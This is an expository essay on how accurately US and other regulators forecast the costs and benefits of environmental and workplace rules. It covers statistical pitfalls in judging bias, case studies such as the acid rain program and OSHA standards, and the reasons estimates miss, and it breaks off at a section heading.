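Companies that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and their forecasts were less accurate than the government's in every survey that separates the two. In the 1980 survey by Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, industry overestimated capital costs in four of five cases and EPA in three, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In 2002 Anderson and Sherwood compared forecasts for six fuel rules and 11 vehicle standards with the price increases that followed. EPA's forecasts were usually too high but closer than industry's. A Stockholm Environment Institute study from the same year found that the cost figures European companies gave during negotiations were consistently higher than the later costs.

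Goodstein and Hodges (1997) made the best-known claim of large errors in *Polluted Data*, a magazine article on a dozen environmental and workplace rules. In a longer paper on the same research, Hodges reported that the cost forecast was too high in all 12 cases and more than twice the later figure in 11. Goodstein and Hodges concluded that reducing pollution at its source is "almost certain to be (substantially) cheaper than we think".

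Goodstein and Hodges's research is weak evidence about regulators, because Hodges mostly used industry's forecasts. Harrington and colleagues raise two further objections. Goodstein and Hodges did not deal with the baseline, so they may have credited some rules with reductions that would have happened anyway. They also sometimes compared an early forecast with a later one instead of an outcome. If the later forecast was wrong too, the difference between the two doesn't measure the early forecast's error.

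### How often the error reaches a factor of ten

The table shows how large some of the errors were. The figures come from the case descriptions by Harrington and colleagues, who included a few industry forecasts for comparison. Some rows cover only part of a rule's cost.

| Rule and measure | Forecast by | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke ovens, three steel companies | OSHA's consultant | $91 million | $5–7 million | 13–18 |
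| Acid rain program, cost per ton | Industry | up to $1,500 | about $150 | 10 |
| California low-emission cars, per car | Industry | $788 | $83 | 9.5 |
| Lead in workplaces, capital cost | OSHA | $150 million | $20 million | 7.5 |
| Los Angeles area nitrogen oxide credits | Regional agency | $11,257 | about $1,800 | 6.3 |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, yearly cost | OSHA | $280 million | $83 million | 3.4 |
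| California cleaner gasoline, per gallon | State agency | 12–17 cents | 5.4 cents | 2.2–3.1 |
| California low-emission cars, per car | State agency | $170 | $83 | 2.0 |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, yearly cost | OSHA | $11.4 million | $6.0 million | 1.9 |
| Ontario wastewater monitoring | Province | C$43.6 million | C$50.9 million | 0.9 |

The coke oven forecast is the only agency estimate here that was more than ten times the actual cost, and incomplete compliance explains much of that gap. Industry made the other two errors of about that size. For low-emission cars, where the two kinds of forecast can be compared directly, California's estimate was twice the later cost and industry's was more than nine times that cost.

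The acid rain program is the usual example of a tenfold error. Permits sold for as little as $75 a ton in 1997, and the highest industry forecast had been 20 times that. Supporters of regulation cited the gap as evidence that the government overestimates costs. The economist Dallas Burtraw thinks the fair comparison is between a forecast price of $250 and an actual price of about $125, which is an error of a factor of two.

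Simpson collected 18 rules with clear figures for both the government's forecast of total cost and the actual total cost. The forecasts ranged from 0.207 to 11.2 times the actual cost. The rule with the worst underestimate cost almost five times its forecast.

Agencies sometimes greatly underestimate costs. In 2010 EPA issued a rule requiring fuel companies to blend set amounts of biofuel into gasoline and diesel or buy credits from others. The price of the credits gives an upper limit on how much the rule raised fuel prices. Morgenstern reports that the credit price rose to as much as 15 times EPA's cost estimate in 2013 and 2014. Speculation probably contributed to the peaks, but average credit prices were also well above the estimate.

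Sometimes the forecast has the wrong sign. EPA expected its 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. After the ban, EPA allowed farmers in several southern states to use paraquat, a more cost-effective weedkiller, and they saved around $400,000 a year. A ratio can't describe this kind of error, so a survey that reports only ratios has to leave it out.

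Agency estimates in these samples were therefore rarely off by a factor of ten, but they were often off by a factor of two to eight, which is still enough to reverse many decisions.

### Why an average ratio above one does not prove bias

A forecasting method is statistically biased if it would be wrong on average over a very large number of rules. Simpson shows that forecasts can average a multiple of the later cost without the method being biased, although many writers who summarize the evidence infer bias from such averages.

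Suppose that an agency forecasts a cost of $100 million, and that the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million. The average cost is $100 million, so the forecast is unbiased. But:

Mean ratio of forecast to outcome = ½ × (100/50) + ½ × (100/150) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.67 = 1.33

A researcher who studied many such rules would report that the agency overestimates costs by a third. The reason is that a cost $50 million below the forecast doubles the ratio, whereas a cost $50 million above it lowers the ratio only to 0.67. With F for the forecast, C for the actual cost and E for the average over all possible outcomes, the general statement is:

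If E(C) = F, then E(F/C) = F × E(1/C) ≥ F / E(C) = 1

The middle step follows from Jensen's inequality because the curve of 1/C bends upward. The two sides are equal only when the cost is certain. If a rule might cost almost nothing, the average ratio has no upper limit.

Dividing the outcome by the forecast instead avoids this problem. In the example, the average is then ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1. The choice makes a large difference for the eight government forecasts in the table. Using the middle of each range, the average ratio of forecast to outcome is about 5, while the average ratio of outcome to forecast is 0.40, which suggests that forecasts were about two and a half times too high.

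### Why a majority of overestimates does not prove it either

Simply counting overestimates avoids the problem with ratios, but it has a problem of its own. Suppose that the actual cost is 0.8 times the forecast in three cases out of four and 1.6 times the forecast in the fourth. The average is:

¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 1.6 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1

The forecast is too high three times out of four, yet it is right on average, because one large overrun makes up for three modest savings. (The 25% yardstick would class the three savings as accurate. With 0.7 and 1.9 instead of 0.8 and 1.6, it would class them as overestimates, and the average would still be 1.)

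Simpson gives reasons to expect costs to follow this lopsided pattern. Analysts usually estimate total cost by multiplying cost per plant by the number of plants, and both are uncertain. If each were equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum, the total would average a quarter of its highest possible value but fall below that average about 60% of the time. Very high totals are rare because both numbers must be high at once, but they raise the average. New technology could have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally find none.

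Leaving out the accurate and unclear cases, the 2000 survey by Harrington and colleagues has 14 overestimates of total cost and three underestimates. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least 14 of the 17 would be overestimates less than 1% of the time. If unbiased forecasts were too high in 60% of cases, this would happen about 5% of the time, and if they were too high in 75% of cases, about 35% of the time. Unbiased forecasting is therefore a good explanation of the count only if the errors are strongly lopsided. This calculation treats the rules as independent and randomly chosen, which they are not.

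The samples here are so small that a single large overrun can offset many savings and change the verdict on bias. Across the eight government forecasts in the table, actual cost averaged only 40% of the forecast, which seems to show a heavy bias toward overestimation. Adding a ninth rule that cost almost six times its forecast would raise the average to 100%. Credit prices under the biofuel rule peaked at 15 times EPA's estimate, and the worst underestimate among Simpson's 18 rules was nearly fivefold.

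### Simpson's test

Simpson proposed a different test, which was to fit a straight line to the 18 pairs of figures:

Later estimate = a + b × forecast

If forecasts are unbiased, a should be 0 and b should be 1. Simpson estimated a at −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and b at 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Chance could explain both differences from the unbiased values, so the test gives no reason to call the forecasts biased.

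The result is not strong evidence that the forecasts are unbiased either. Given the standard error, b could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.13. Eight of the 18 rules are the Dutch ones, whose forecasts were unusually good, and only one is from EPA. The most expensive rules also carry the most weight in this kind of fit, although Simpson reached the same conclusion after adjusting for that. The journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), gives the same caution about bias because the data are limited and noisy.

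Simpson concludes that agencies should not start marking down their cost estimates to correct for a supposed bias. That is sensible at least for a uniform correction, since halving every forecast would improve some of the OSHA figures but make the worst underestimates twice as bad. Simpson suspects that the real problem is less that the estimates are biased than "that they are bad", and the fact that estimates ranged from a fifth of the outcome to 11 times it supports this.

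### Small samples and rules that nobody can check

Most of the surveys are too small to show a tendency reliably. In the British study, the government overestimated the costs of five rules and underestimated the costs of two. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, there would still be a 23% chance of at least five overestimates among seven rules.

Combining the surveys is of limited help because they reuse some of the same cases. Harrington and colleagues took six of their eight OSHA rules from the Office of Technology Assessment. The White House budget office's 2005 review, which also covered benefits, then took nine cases from Harrington and colleagues. The surveys by Harrington and colleagues and by Fraas and colleagues both include leaded gasoline, the acid rain program and the vehicle testing program. Simpson tried to assemble a larger sample from the existing surveys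 but had to discard most of the cases, including 21 of the 28 in Harrington and colleagues' 2000 survey, because they lacked comparable figures for total cost.

The rules studied were also not a random sample. Researchers study rules for which data exist, and the US government publishes far more about power plants than about most other businesses. Of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, 11 concern the acid rain program, while eight of the 13 rules have just one study each. Market-based rules are a tiny share of US regulation but made up eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 survey. Permit prices make their costs easy to observe, and Harrington and colleagues admit that economists take a special interest in how such rules perform because they see them as their own idea. Agencies overestimated unit cost for nearly all of these market-based rules, so including so many of them makes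 overestimation look more common than it probably is.

Resources for the Future tried to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, such as every limit on toxic air pollution under one section of the Clean Air Act. Missing data made that impossible, so the institute invited researchers to propose cases instead.

Even a complete study of existing rules would leave out those that agencies considered and dropped. For example, an agency might consider ten rules that would each cost $100 million and bring $120 million in benefits. If it forecasts a cost of $50 million for five of them and $150 million for the other five, its forecasts are right on average. It adopts the first five and drops the others because their forecast costs exceed their benefits. Researchers can later check only the adopted rules, so they will conclude that the agency underestimates costs by half.

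If agencies do screen rules by forecast cost, the surveys omit some of the worst overestimates and so understate the tendency to overestimate costs. This effect should be small where the law requires an agency to set a limit without weighing costs against benefits, as it does for OSHA's health standards.

Changes to a rule after adoption can similarly hide underestimates of its cost. When a rule proves much more expensive than expected, the people who pay for it complain, and the government may relax it. EPA predicted that a complete ban on aldicarb would cost $135 million. Potatoes accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use, but the substitutes worked so badly on them that a plant virus spread, which alone may have caused losses of more than $100 million. EPA then allowed aldicarb again in some places. EPA also cut the required amounts of biofuel after credit prices rose. Researchers who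 measure costs after such changes can't observe what the original rule would have cost. This makes overruns look rarer and smaller than they would have been, and nobody can tell from adopted rules alone whether this effect outweighs that of the rules agencies dropped.

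## Why cost estimates miss

Many writers credit new technology when a rule costs less than forecast, and Harrington and colleagues agree that unexpected innovation explains much of the overestimation in their sample. But Fraas and colleagues looked for causes in 13 EPA rules and found mistakes about the baseline in eight and neglected technology in only six. Firms may also spend less than forecast because they don't comply, because the agency softened the rule, or because its analysts gave an upper limit rather than a best guess. A cheaper way of complying benefits society, but lower spending may not if it comes with less protection.

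### How errors combine

Two simple formulas help to separate these cases:

Total cost = number of plants × cost per plant

Cost per unit removed = cost per plant / (emissions before − emissions after)

The table applies them to the imaginary rule from Harrington and colleagues, in which the regulator expects 100 plants to cut their daily emissions from 100 units to 25 at a cost of $200,000 per plant.

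| | Plants | Emissions per plant, before and after | Cost per plant | Total cost | Cost per unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 100 to 25 | $200,000 | $20 million | $2,667 |
| Compliance is cheaper | 100 | 100 to 25 | $100,000 | $10 million | $1,333 |
| There are more plants | 150 | 100 to 25 | $200,000 | $30 million | $2,667 |
| Plants were cleaner at the start | 100 | 50 to 25 | $200,000 | $20 million | $8,000 |
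| Plants clean up less | 100 | 100 to 50 | $200,000 | $20 million | $4,000 |
| More plants, cleaner at the start, cheaper compliance | 200 | 50 to 25 | $100,000 | $20 million | $4,000 |

People who say that regulators overestimate costs usually mean that compliance turned out cheaper than expected. If there are more plants than expected, the total cost is higher than estimated, even though the estimated cost per unit of pollution removed is right. If the plants were cleaner at the start than expected, the regulator gets the total right but underestimates the cost per unit. For example, every plant might spend the expected amount and reach the target, but cut pollution by only a third as much as expected. When several errors occur together they multiply, and they can cancel out in the total.

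Estimates for real rules contain the same errors, though the cases are less tidy. In 1972 OSHA's consultant assumed that workers breathed far more asbestos than they did, and so estimated the cost of the new limit at about twice the true figure. Under EPA's 1992 program for testing and repairing polluting cars, the cost per car in Arizona was slightly above the forecast, but repairs reduced emissions much less than EPA had expected. Repairs also improved the fuel economy of cars that failed the test by 3.5%, compared with the 12.6% EPA had predicted.

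When OSHA limited ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, in 1984, it underestimated how far hospitals would cut exposure. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, OSHA had the price of the main equipment about right, but hospitals spent somewhat more than the forecast $23.7 million a year. This was partly because about three-quarters of them cut exposure well below the limit, out of concern about long-term health risks and future lawsuits.

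### Sulfur dioxide: which figures to compare

Much of the apparent tenfold error in cost estimates for the acid rain program comes from comparing different kinds of cost. The 1990 law capped power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions at about half their 1980 level. Plants receive a fixed number of permits each year, each covering one ton of emissions, and can trade or save them. The program covered the 110 dirtiest plants from 1995 and nearly all fossil-fuel plants from 2000.

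Carol Browner, the head of EPA in 1997, was among those who compared industry's $1,500 forecast with the market price of a permit. Burtraw (1998), in *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits*, objects that this compares an early permit price with a cost that utilities would not face until about 2010. Permit prices follow marginal cost, the cost of removing the last and most expensive ton. Utilities can save permits, so today's price should equal the marginal cost they expect later, discounted to the present. If permits were cheaper than that, utilities would buy them now to avoid more expensive cuts later, and the price would rise.

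In 1998, Burtraw and three colleagues projected a marginal cost of $291 a ton for 2010. At the 8% interest rate that Burtraw uses:

Value in 1997 = $291 / 1.08^13 = $107

Burtraw puts the figure at about $95. Permits sold for $100 to $110 for most of 1997, so the low price was consistent with a future cost nearly three times as high. The table shows the forecast that the consulting firm ICF prepared for EPA in 1990, adjusted the same way. All figures are per ton in 1995 dollars.

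| | 1990 forecast for EPA | 1998 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost in 2010 | $579–760 | $291 |
| The same, discounted to 1997 | $213–279 | $107 |
| Average cost in 2010 | $280–467 | $174 |

Compared on the same basis, the forecast made for EPA was 1.6 to 2.7 times the later figure. But both figures were projections for a year that was still far off.

Smith, Platt and Ellerman, in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, find a smaller error. They put early forecasts of average cost under the full cap at $225 to $500 a ton and the latest projections at $185 to $220. They put actual average cost in the first years at about $200. They also point out that a temporary surplus of permits can push the permit price below the full cost of control, because the price then leaves out what utilities have already spent on equipment. Two studies put average cost in 1995 at $210 and $291 a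 ton, when permits cost about $90.

Some of the highest forecasts were for bills other than the one Congress adopted. A 1983 bill would have forced the 50 dirtiest plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from exhaust gas. A government study estimated that it would cost $7.9 billion a year, and an industry study estimated $11.5 billion. For a more flexible bill in 1986, industry estimated $7.5 billion, and two government estimates ranged from $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion. Industry's forecasts were the highest both times, but requiring a particular technology also raised the estimates a lot. A 1990 forecast for EPA estimated that the program Congress adopted would cost $1.9 billion to $5.5 billion.

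### Why removing sulfur became cheaper

Part of the fall in costs came from better technology. Harrington and colleagues report that forecasters expected scrubbers to remove 80% to 85% of the sulfur, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Engineers also thought older boilers could burn mixtures with no more than 5% low-sulfur coal, but after experiments and minor modifications, some plants burned mixtures with 40%.

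A larger part came from the price of coal. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) estimated that in the decade before 1995, technical improvements lowered marginal cost at plants without scrubbers by almost $50 a ton and cheaper fuel lowered it by about $200. Railroad deregulation had made low-sulfur coal from the West much less expensive to ship. Some plants would have switched to that coal without the program, so the baseline estimate was wrong as well as the cost estimate.

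The program probably caused part of the fall in coal prices. Burtraw argues that it made coal mines, railroads and scrubber manufacturers compete with one another for the utilities' business, which put downward pressure on all their prices. A law that required scrubbers would have given utilities little reason to look for cheaper coal.

Permit trading itself saved less than its supporters claimed. Carlson and colleagues compared what utilities spent with the lowest cost of achieving the same total emissions. Utilities spent $280 million more than this minimum in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996, because many preferred to cut their own emissions and hardly used the market. The main saving came from the freedom to choose a method, which a limit on each plant's emission rate would also have allowed. Carlson and colleagues expected trading to save $784 million a year in the long run compared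 with such a limit, and almost $1.6 billion a year compared with compulsory scrubbers.

Firms' freedom to choose how to comply also helps explain why agencies overestimated unit costs for nearly all the market-based rules in the surveys. The more options firms have, the harder it is for an analyst to predict which will be cheapest. Yet the forecast of total cost for the first years of the acid rain program was about right. Utilities had built expensive scrubbers early, and they removed more sulfur than required in order to save permits for later. The extra tons removed offset the lower cost per ton.

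### Technology that analysts missed or counted on

Agencies usually estimate costs from equipment already in use. In 1986 nobody could manufacture the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, so the first analysis of phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did not assume it would be available. From 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. The new process for stripping gas out of PVC resin is a similar case.

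Sometimes people could comply with a rule just by changing their practices. Officials expected a strict limit on residues of the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted after the limit took effect and destroyed only three.

Cheaper ways to comply take time to develop. Harrington and colleagues suggest that an industry may give an honest estimate of the cost of complying at once, delay the rule by protesting, and use the delay to find a cheaper method. Critics may then cite the original estimate as a false alarm. EPA's cost estimate for the CFC phaseout was too low, partly because the cuts came before cheaper substitutes were ready. In 1988 EPA analyzed cuts of 40% by 1994 and 70% by 1998, but governments tightened the treaty and the cuts came by 1990 and 1993.

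Agencies sometimes fail to predict that companies will comply by using a method that already exists. In 1987 OSHA expected metal foundries to reduce formaldehyde by adding ventilation and enclosures, but most bought lower-formaldehyde resins already on the market. Total cost was about half the forecast, even though the Office of Technology Assessment found that OSHA had underestimated the cost of ventilation. In 2004 EPA assumed that most car plants would install equipment to clean their exhaust, although it knew that changing the paint was the cheapest way to reduce toxic emissions. Fraas and colleagues report that companies reformulated their paint and spread the expense over all their plants.

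Analysts who do count on new technology can err in the other direction. EPA expected the 2010 biofuel rule to bring 4.25 billion gallons of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste in 2016 and 16 billion in 2022. Production fell far short, and fuel companies had to use more biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol, which cost more. EPA had also forecast that the rule would save money because gasoline would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close together.

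Analysts have better grounds for lowering a cost estimate to allow for innovation when a cheaper method is already in trials or on sale, so they should not lower every estimate automatically.

### Investment that firms wanted anyway

In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers, from 1,000 micrograms per cubic meter of air to 200 for yarn-making and 750 for weaving. OSHA estimated that fitting existing machines with enclosures, ventilation and filters would cost $280.3 million a year in 1982 dollars. The Office of Technology Assessment put the mills' actual spending at $82.8 million.

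Foreign competition had forced the mills to modernize. The new machines ran faster, needed fewer workers and made better cloth, and also produced less dust. OSHA had also counted too many plants and workers. A 1992 study by the economist Kip Viscusi found even larger gaps. Capital costs were $269 million, compared with a forecast of $1.4 billion, and yearly operating costs were $29 million, compared with a forecast of $173 million.

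The rule's true cost depends on when the mills would have replaced their machines. A mill might be able to retrofit an old machine for $1 million, or replace it for $5 million, as it planned to do in two years anyway. If it buys the new machine now, the rule costs it about $630,000, which is the cost of making the purchase two years early at 7% interest. An analyst who assumed a retrofit would estimate $1 million, and one who attributed the whole purchase to the rule would estimate $5 million.

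OSHA expected the mills to modernize and discussed this in its analysis, but it based its cost estimate on retrofits. The agency had to show that mills could afford to comply, and the higher retrofit estimate was a safer test of that.

### Low spending because firms did not comply

The cost estimate for the 1978 lead standard looks like an even larger overestimate, but for a different reason. OSHA lowered the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50. For secondary smelters, which recover lead from old batteries and other scrap, the usual comparison is between a forecast of $150 million in capital spending and actual spending of no more than $20 million, both in 1992 dollars.

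That forecast comes from a revision in the early 1980s. When OSHA issued the rule, it said it could not determine the cost of reaching 50 micrograms. It mentioned only an upper limit of about $91 million in 1976 dollars (roughly $207 million in 1992 dollars) for rebuilding the whole industry around a new smelting process.

The industry never rebuilt its plants, and the only US secondary smelter that used the new process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Most plants added some ventilation but relied mainly on respirators, protective clothing and washing facilities. In 1994 most still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms, and at their rate of progress they would have needed decades to reach 50. A sharp fall in the price of lead after 1979 had driven many small smelters out of business and left the others with less to invest. OSHA did little to enforce the requirement for engineering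 controls.

Workers benefited, because the lead in their blood fell appreciably, but the air did not become as clean as OSHA had assumed in its cost estimate. Harrington and colleagues therefore conclude that OSHA underestimated the rule's unit cost and overestimated its total cost. The two errors are connected, since plants often delay controls that prove harder or more expensive than the regulator expected. OSHA's coke oven standard is another example.

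Low total spending is weak evidence that a regulation was cheap unless someone has also measured the pollution or exposure. Mills spent less than a third of the forecast amount on controlling cotton dust, and they did reduce it. Nobody knows what full compliance would have cost in the case of lead.

### How agencies arrive at their figures

Rules often change between the proposal and the final version. Richard Morgenstern and Marc Landy found in 1997 that agencies had made cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 rules they studied. Typical changes exempt part of an industry or give firms more time to comply. Agencies sometimes make these changes days before publishing a rule, without consulting their economists, so the published estimate may be for a stricter rule than the one firms must follow. Harrington and colleagues find such changes in the rules on leaded gasoline, CFCs and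 cleaner-burning gasoline. They think agencies often fail to update their estimates, but they rely on anecdotes and know of no formal study.

Agencies also have legal reasons to estimate high. Many US laws require regulators to base a limit on the best available or achievable technology. The agency must then name equipment that would meet the limit and show that the industry could afford it. The agency may lose in court if its estimate is too low, but a high estimate seldom causes legal trouble if the industry could still afford to comply. The EPA office that limited industrial water pollution routinely tried to estimate the most that compliance could cost. Firms may use any method that meets the limit, so they will choose the agency's technology only if nothing else is cheaper.

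A company that sees a cost estimate far below its own will complain and send the agency data, but it has no reason to report an estimate that is too high. Suppose a rule will cost $100 million and the agency's first estimate is equally likely to be $50 million, $100 million or $150 million. If companies always get the low estimate corrected to $100 million, the published estimates will average about $117 million, even though the agency's first estimates were right on average.

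EPA's water pollution rules of 1972 to 1978 fit this pattern. Industry sent nearly all the detailed comments. Between the first consultant's report and the final rules, EPA loosened the limits but raised its cost estimates. Some of the increases may have been justified, since companies know more about their plants than a consultant does.

These explanations are plausible but hard to test. Fraas and colleagues left the motives of EPA's staff out of their review because they could not determine them from the available studies. Harrington and colleagues say their sample is too small to rank the causes.

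### Industry's own estimates

Industry forecast a cost of $788 a car for California's low-emission cars, while the state regulator had cut its own estimate from $170 to $114 by 1994. Exaggeration probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two sides treated indirect costs differently. Studies made after the standard took effect disagreed for the same reason. A later figure of $83 a car comes from a survey by the agency that wrote the rule.

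Companies may overestimate costs without meaning to. Finding the cheapest way to comply takes engineers' time, and a firm may not want to spend it on a proposal that could still change. If asked for a figure, the firm will quote the price of standard equipment. Agencies depend on such figures because they get much of their data from trade associations and from consultants who used to work in the industry.

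In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel pointed out that whether a firm gains from a high cost estimate depends on the type of rule. If the government plans to charge a fee for each ton of pollution, firms want it to believe that cleaning up is cheap, so that it sets a low fee. If it plans to issue permits, they want it to believe that cleaning up is expensive, so that it issues more. Some firms may also welcome a rule that hurts their competitors. The chemical company DuPont owned patents on several substitutes for CFCs and may have seen the phaseout as a chance to gain market share.

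### Costs that estimates leave out

Most of the causes so far make estimates too high. Omissions make them too low, at least as a measure of what a rule costs society. Harrington and colleagues adapted a list of costs from earlier work and noted which ones US agencies include:

| How often agencies count it | Type of cost |
|---|---|
| Routinely | Equipment, operation and maintenance |
| Sometimes | Legal costs, waiting time, effects on other pollutants and natural resources, changes in the upkeep of other equipment, workers' health, job losses, plant closures |
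| Rarely | Government monitoring and enforcement |
| Never | Managers' time, disrupted production, discouraged investment, slower innovation, customers' switch to other products |

Some cost estimates leave out part of what a rule covers. Art Fraas and Randall Lutter found in 1996 that EPA had omitted an important group of wastes, including batteries and fluorescent lamps, from its cost estimates for three of five hazardous waste rules. EPA had been unsure whether the rules would apply to these wastes, and it lacked data. It later decided that they did, then exempted the wastes in another rule, at an estimated saving of $200 million. Fraas and Lutter infer that the original estimates were too low by about that amount.

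Managers' time is harder to measure. An executive who spends a month on permits cannot spend it on a new product, but that loss does not appear on any invoice. Estimates can also omit savings. Agencies do not count savings from cleaner technology that results from a rule, although they have counted savings from lower fuel use and, for lead in drinking water, from fewer mineral deposits in pipes.

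The most disputed omission is the effect on the wider economy. Models show large indirect costs for regulation as a whole, but Harrington and colleagues think these costs are negligible for most single rules, which affect only one industry. For sulfur dioxide, however, a 1997 study that Burtraw describes estimated a hidden cost of $1.06 billion a year once the full cap applied, which adds about 70% to the cost of compliance.

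The hidden cost arises because taxes on wages already discourage some people from working. A rule that raises the price of electricity reduces what wages can buy, which discourages work a little more. Tradable permits can raise prices more than an ordinary limit does, because in a competitive market utilities charge customers for the value of the permits, including those they received free. The study estimated that the government could avoid $622 million of the cost if it auctioned the permits and used the money to cut taxes on wages.

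These figures come from economic models, and no one has observed the effect directly. They also depend on how competitive electricity markets become. But electricity is an input to almost everything, so the acid rain program may be an exception to the view that a single rule has negligible effects on the wider economy.

### Why public works usually overrun

Governments are notorious for underestimating the cost of their own projects. A 1992 study by Don Pickrell of rail systems in eight US cities found that local officials had grossly underestimated construction and operating costs and overestimated ridership. Federal subsidies favored expensive projects, which gave officials a reason to make optimistic forecasts. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's infrastructure, is said to have deliberately quoted low prices and asked for more money once construction was under way.

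Harrington and colleagues attribute the contrast to incentives. An agency and its contractors both want a project approved, and neither gains from publicizing rising costs. A regulator faces companies that would prefer no rule and will protest if it underestimates their costs. Military contracts that reimbursed all costs and added a fixed fee also gave contractors little reason to economize, whereas a firm that finds a cheaper way to comply with a rule keeps the savings.

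Honest estimates can go wrong too, in a way that depends on when someone chooses between the options. Suppose that two designs for a bridge would each really cost $100 million, and that the estimate for each is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. The planner picks the design with the lower estimate:

Average estimate for the chosen design = ¾ × $80 million + ¼ × $120 million = $90 million

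The bridge will overrun by $10 million on average, although neither estimate was biased. Economists call this the winner's curse.

The same arithmetic can also make an agency overestimate the cost of a rule. Suppose that firms have two ways to comply, and each is equally likely, independently of the other, to cost $80 million or $120 million. The agency bases its forecast on one of them and correctly estimates an expected cost of $100 million. Firms choose the cheaper option later, when they know both costs, and pay $90 million on average. But an agency that picks its model technology because it looks cheap makes the same mistake as the bridge planner.

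The contrast has exceptions. Robert Haveman's 1972 study found that construction cost forecasts for federal water projects tended to be too high, which is some reason to doubt that the Grand Canyon dams would have run far over budget. Private companies, too, tend to underestimate the cost of the first projects of a new kind, as utilities did with large reactors. Some environmental programs are themselves public works. Harrington and colleagues expect underestimates to be more common for sewage treatment plants and Superfund, the US program to clean up toxic waste sites, than for other regulation.

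## How well benefits were estimated

Researchers check forecasts of benefits less often than forecasts of costs, mainly because benefits are harder to observe. A company that installs a filter to comply with a rule has an invoice for it, but researchers can only work out how many illnesses the rule prevented by estimating how many people would have fallen ill without it.

Benefits are also hard to measure because diseases can take years to appear and can have other causes. The cancers that vinyl chloride caused took about 20 years to appear, but doctors could link angiosarcoma of the liver to the gas because the disease was so rare. Most regulated pollutants contribute to common diseases, such as lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors cannot tell which patients would have stayed well in cleaner air.

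The invented limit would prevent four cancer deaths a year among 10,000 workers, 20 years after exposure. If 20 of these workers would otherwise die each year of cancer from any cause, the rule would lower that to 16, but chance typically moves such a count by four or five from one year to the next. Over ten years the expected totals are 200 and 160, a gap about twice as large as chance usually produces. Researchers could begin to trust the result some 30 years after the rule took effect, provided that nothing else had changed the workers' cancer risk.

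It is easier to check whether pollution or exposure fell as much as the agency expected, but this does not show how much illness the reduction prevented. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies overestimated the reduction about twice as often as they underestimated it. The White House budget office's 2005 review, which also covered benefits, reused nine of Harrington's cases.

### Deaths prevented by six safety standards

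Fatal accidents are easier to count than cancers because death usually follows quickly from an obvious cause. Seong and Mendeloff (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections of the Benefits*, compared OSHA's forecasts for six safety standards from the 1990s with later death counts. OSHA had made each forecast by multiplying two numbers:

Deaths prevented = yearly deaths without the standard × share the standard would prevent

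The last column of the table is a rough break-even calculation. It divides OSHA's forecast of yearly cost by $4.8 million, the value of a statistical life that EPA used in the late 1990s, and leaves out nonfatal injuries and property damage.

| Standard | Deaths OSHA expected to prevent each year | What happened | Deaths needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical work (1990) | 97 of 235 | Fell from 151 a year in 1985–88 to 78 in 1997–2000, partly before the rule | 19 |
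| Hazardous chemical processes (1992) | 132 of 330, then 264 after five years | Fire and explosion deaths halved in 1992, then stopped falling | 185, then 85 |
| Confined spaces (1993) | 54 of 63 | Fell from 38 in 1992 to 12 in the best later year | 42 |
| Electric power (1994) | about 60 of 86 | Little lasting change until 1997, then a fall from 44 to 29 | 5 |
| Logging (1995) | 111 of 158 | No sizable fall | 3 |
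| Scaffolds (1996) | 47 of 79 | Four fewer fatal falls in 2000 than in 1996 | 3 |

Seong and Mendeloff concluded that OSHA had overestimated the deaths prevented in all six cases, though only somewhat for confined spaces. For the two earliest standards, part of the error came from the baseline. Before the government began a full census of workplace deaths in 1992, OSHA scaled up incomplete accident reports. It estimated 235 electrical deaths a year, while the researchers put the number for 1985 at about 135.

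The share of deaths that a standard would prevent was too high every time. For electrical work, OSHA's contractor multiplied four percentages:

0.89 (injuries the standard covers) × 0.75 (injuries related to work practices) × 0.73 (workers who would get training) × 0.85 (injuries not caused by human error) = 0.41

The last factor makes little sense, because the most expensive part of the standard was training, which prevents accidents by reducing human error. OSHA defended its 80% figure for chemical processes partly by noting that it had used similar figures for earlier standards.

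Some states already had similar rules, which gave the researchers a comparison group. If a federal standard saves lives, deaths should fall faster in states without their own rules. For confined spaces, deaths fell at least as fast in the six states with their own rules, so something other than the federal standard may explain part of the decline. In logging, the death rate fell more in the states with their own rules. Safety experts told the researchers that loggers were using more machines, which should have reduced deaths even without a new standard.

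The study left out standards that OSHA expected to prevent few deaths, so underestimates were less likely to appear in its sample. Its simple comparisons can rule out a 70% fall in deaths, but not necessarily one of 10% or 20%.

The researchers did not judge the standards themselves. OSHA's logging forecast was the least accurate of the six, yet the standard would break even if it prevented three of 158 deaths, far too few for the study to detect. The confined-space forecast was the most accurate, but that standard was expected to cost $202 million a year. The deaths that the researchers could track fell by at most 26, short of the 42 needed to break even, so the case for the standard depends on the thousands of injuries OSHA also expected it to prevent.

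Standards expected to cost less than $100 million a year did not require White House review, which may have allowed weaker forecasts through. These cheaper standards also rely more on training, so the study could not separate the effect of the lack of review from the effect of the reliance on training. OSHA was more cautious in 1998, when it predicted that training for forklift and other industrial truck drivers would prevent only 11 of 101 deaths a year.

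### When firms do not comply

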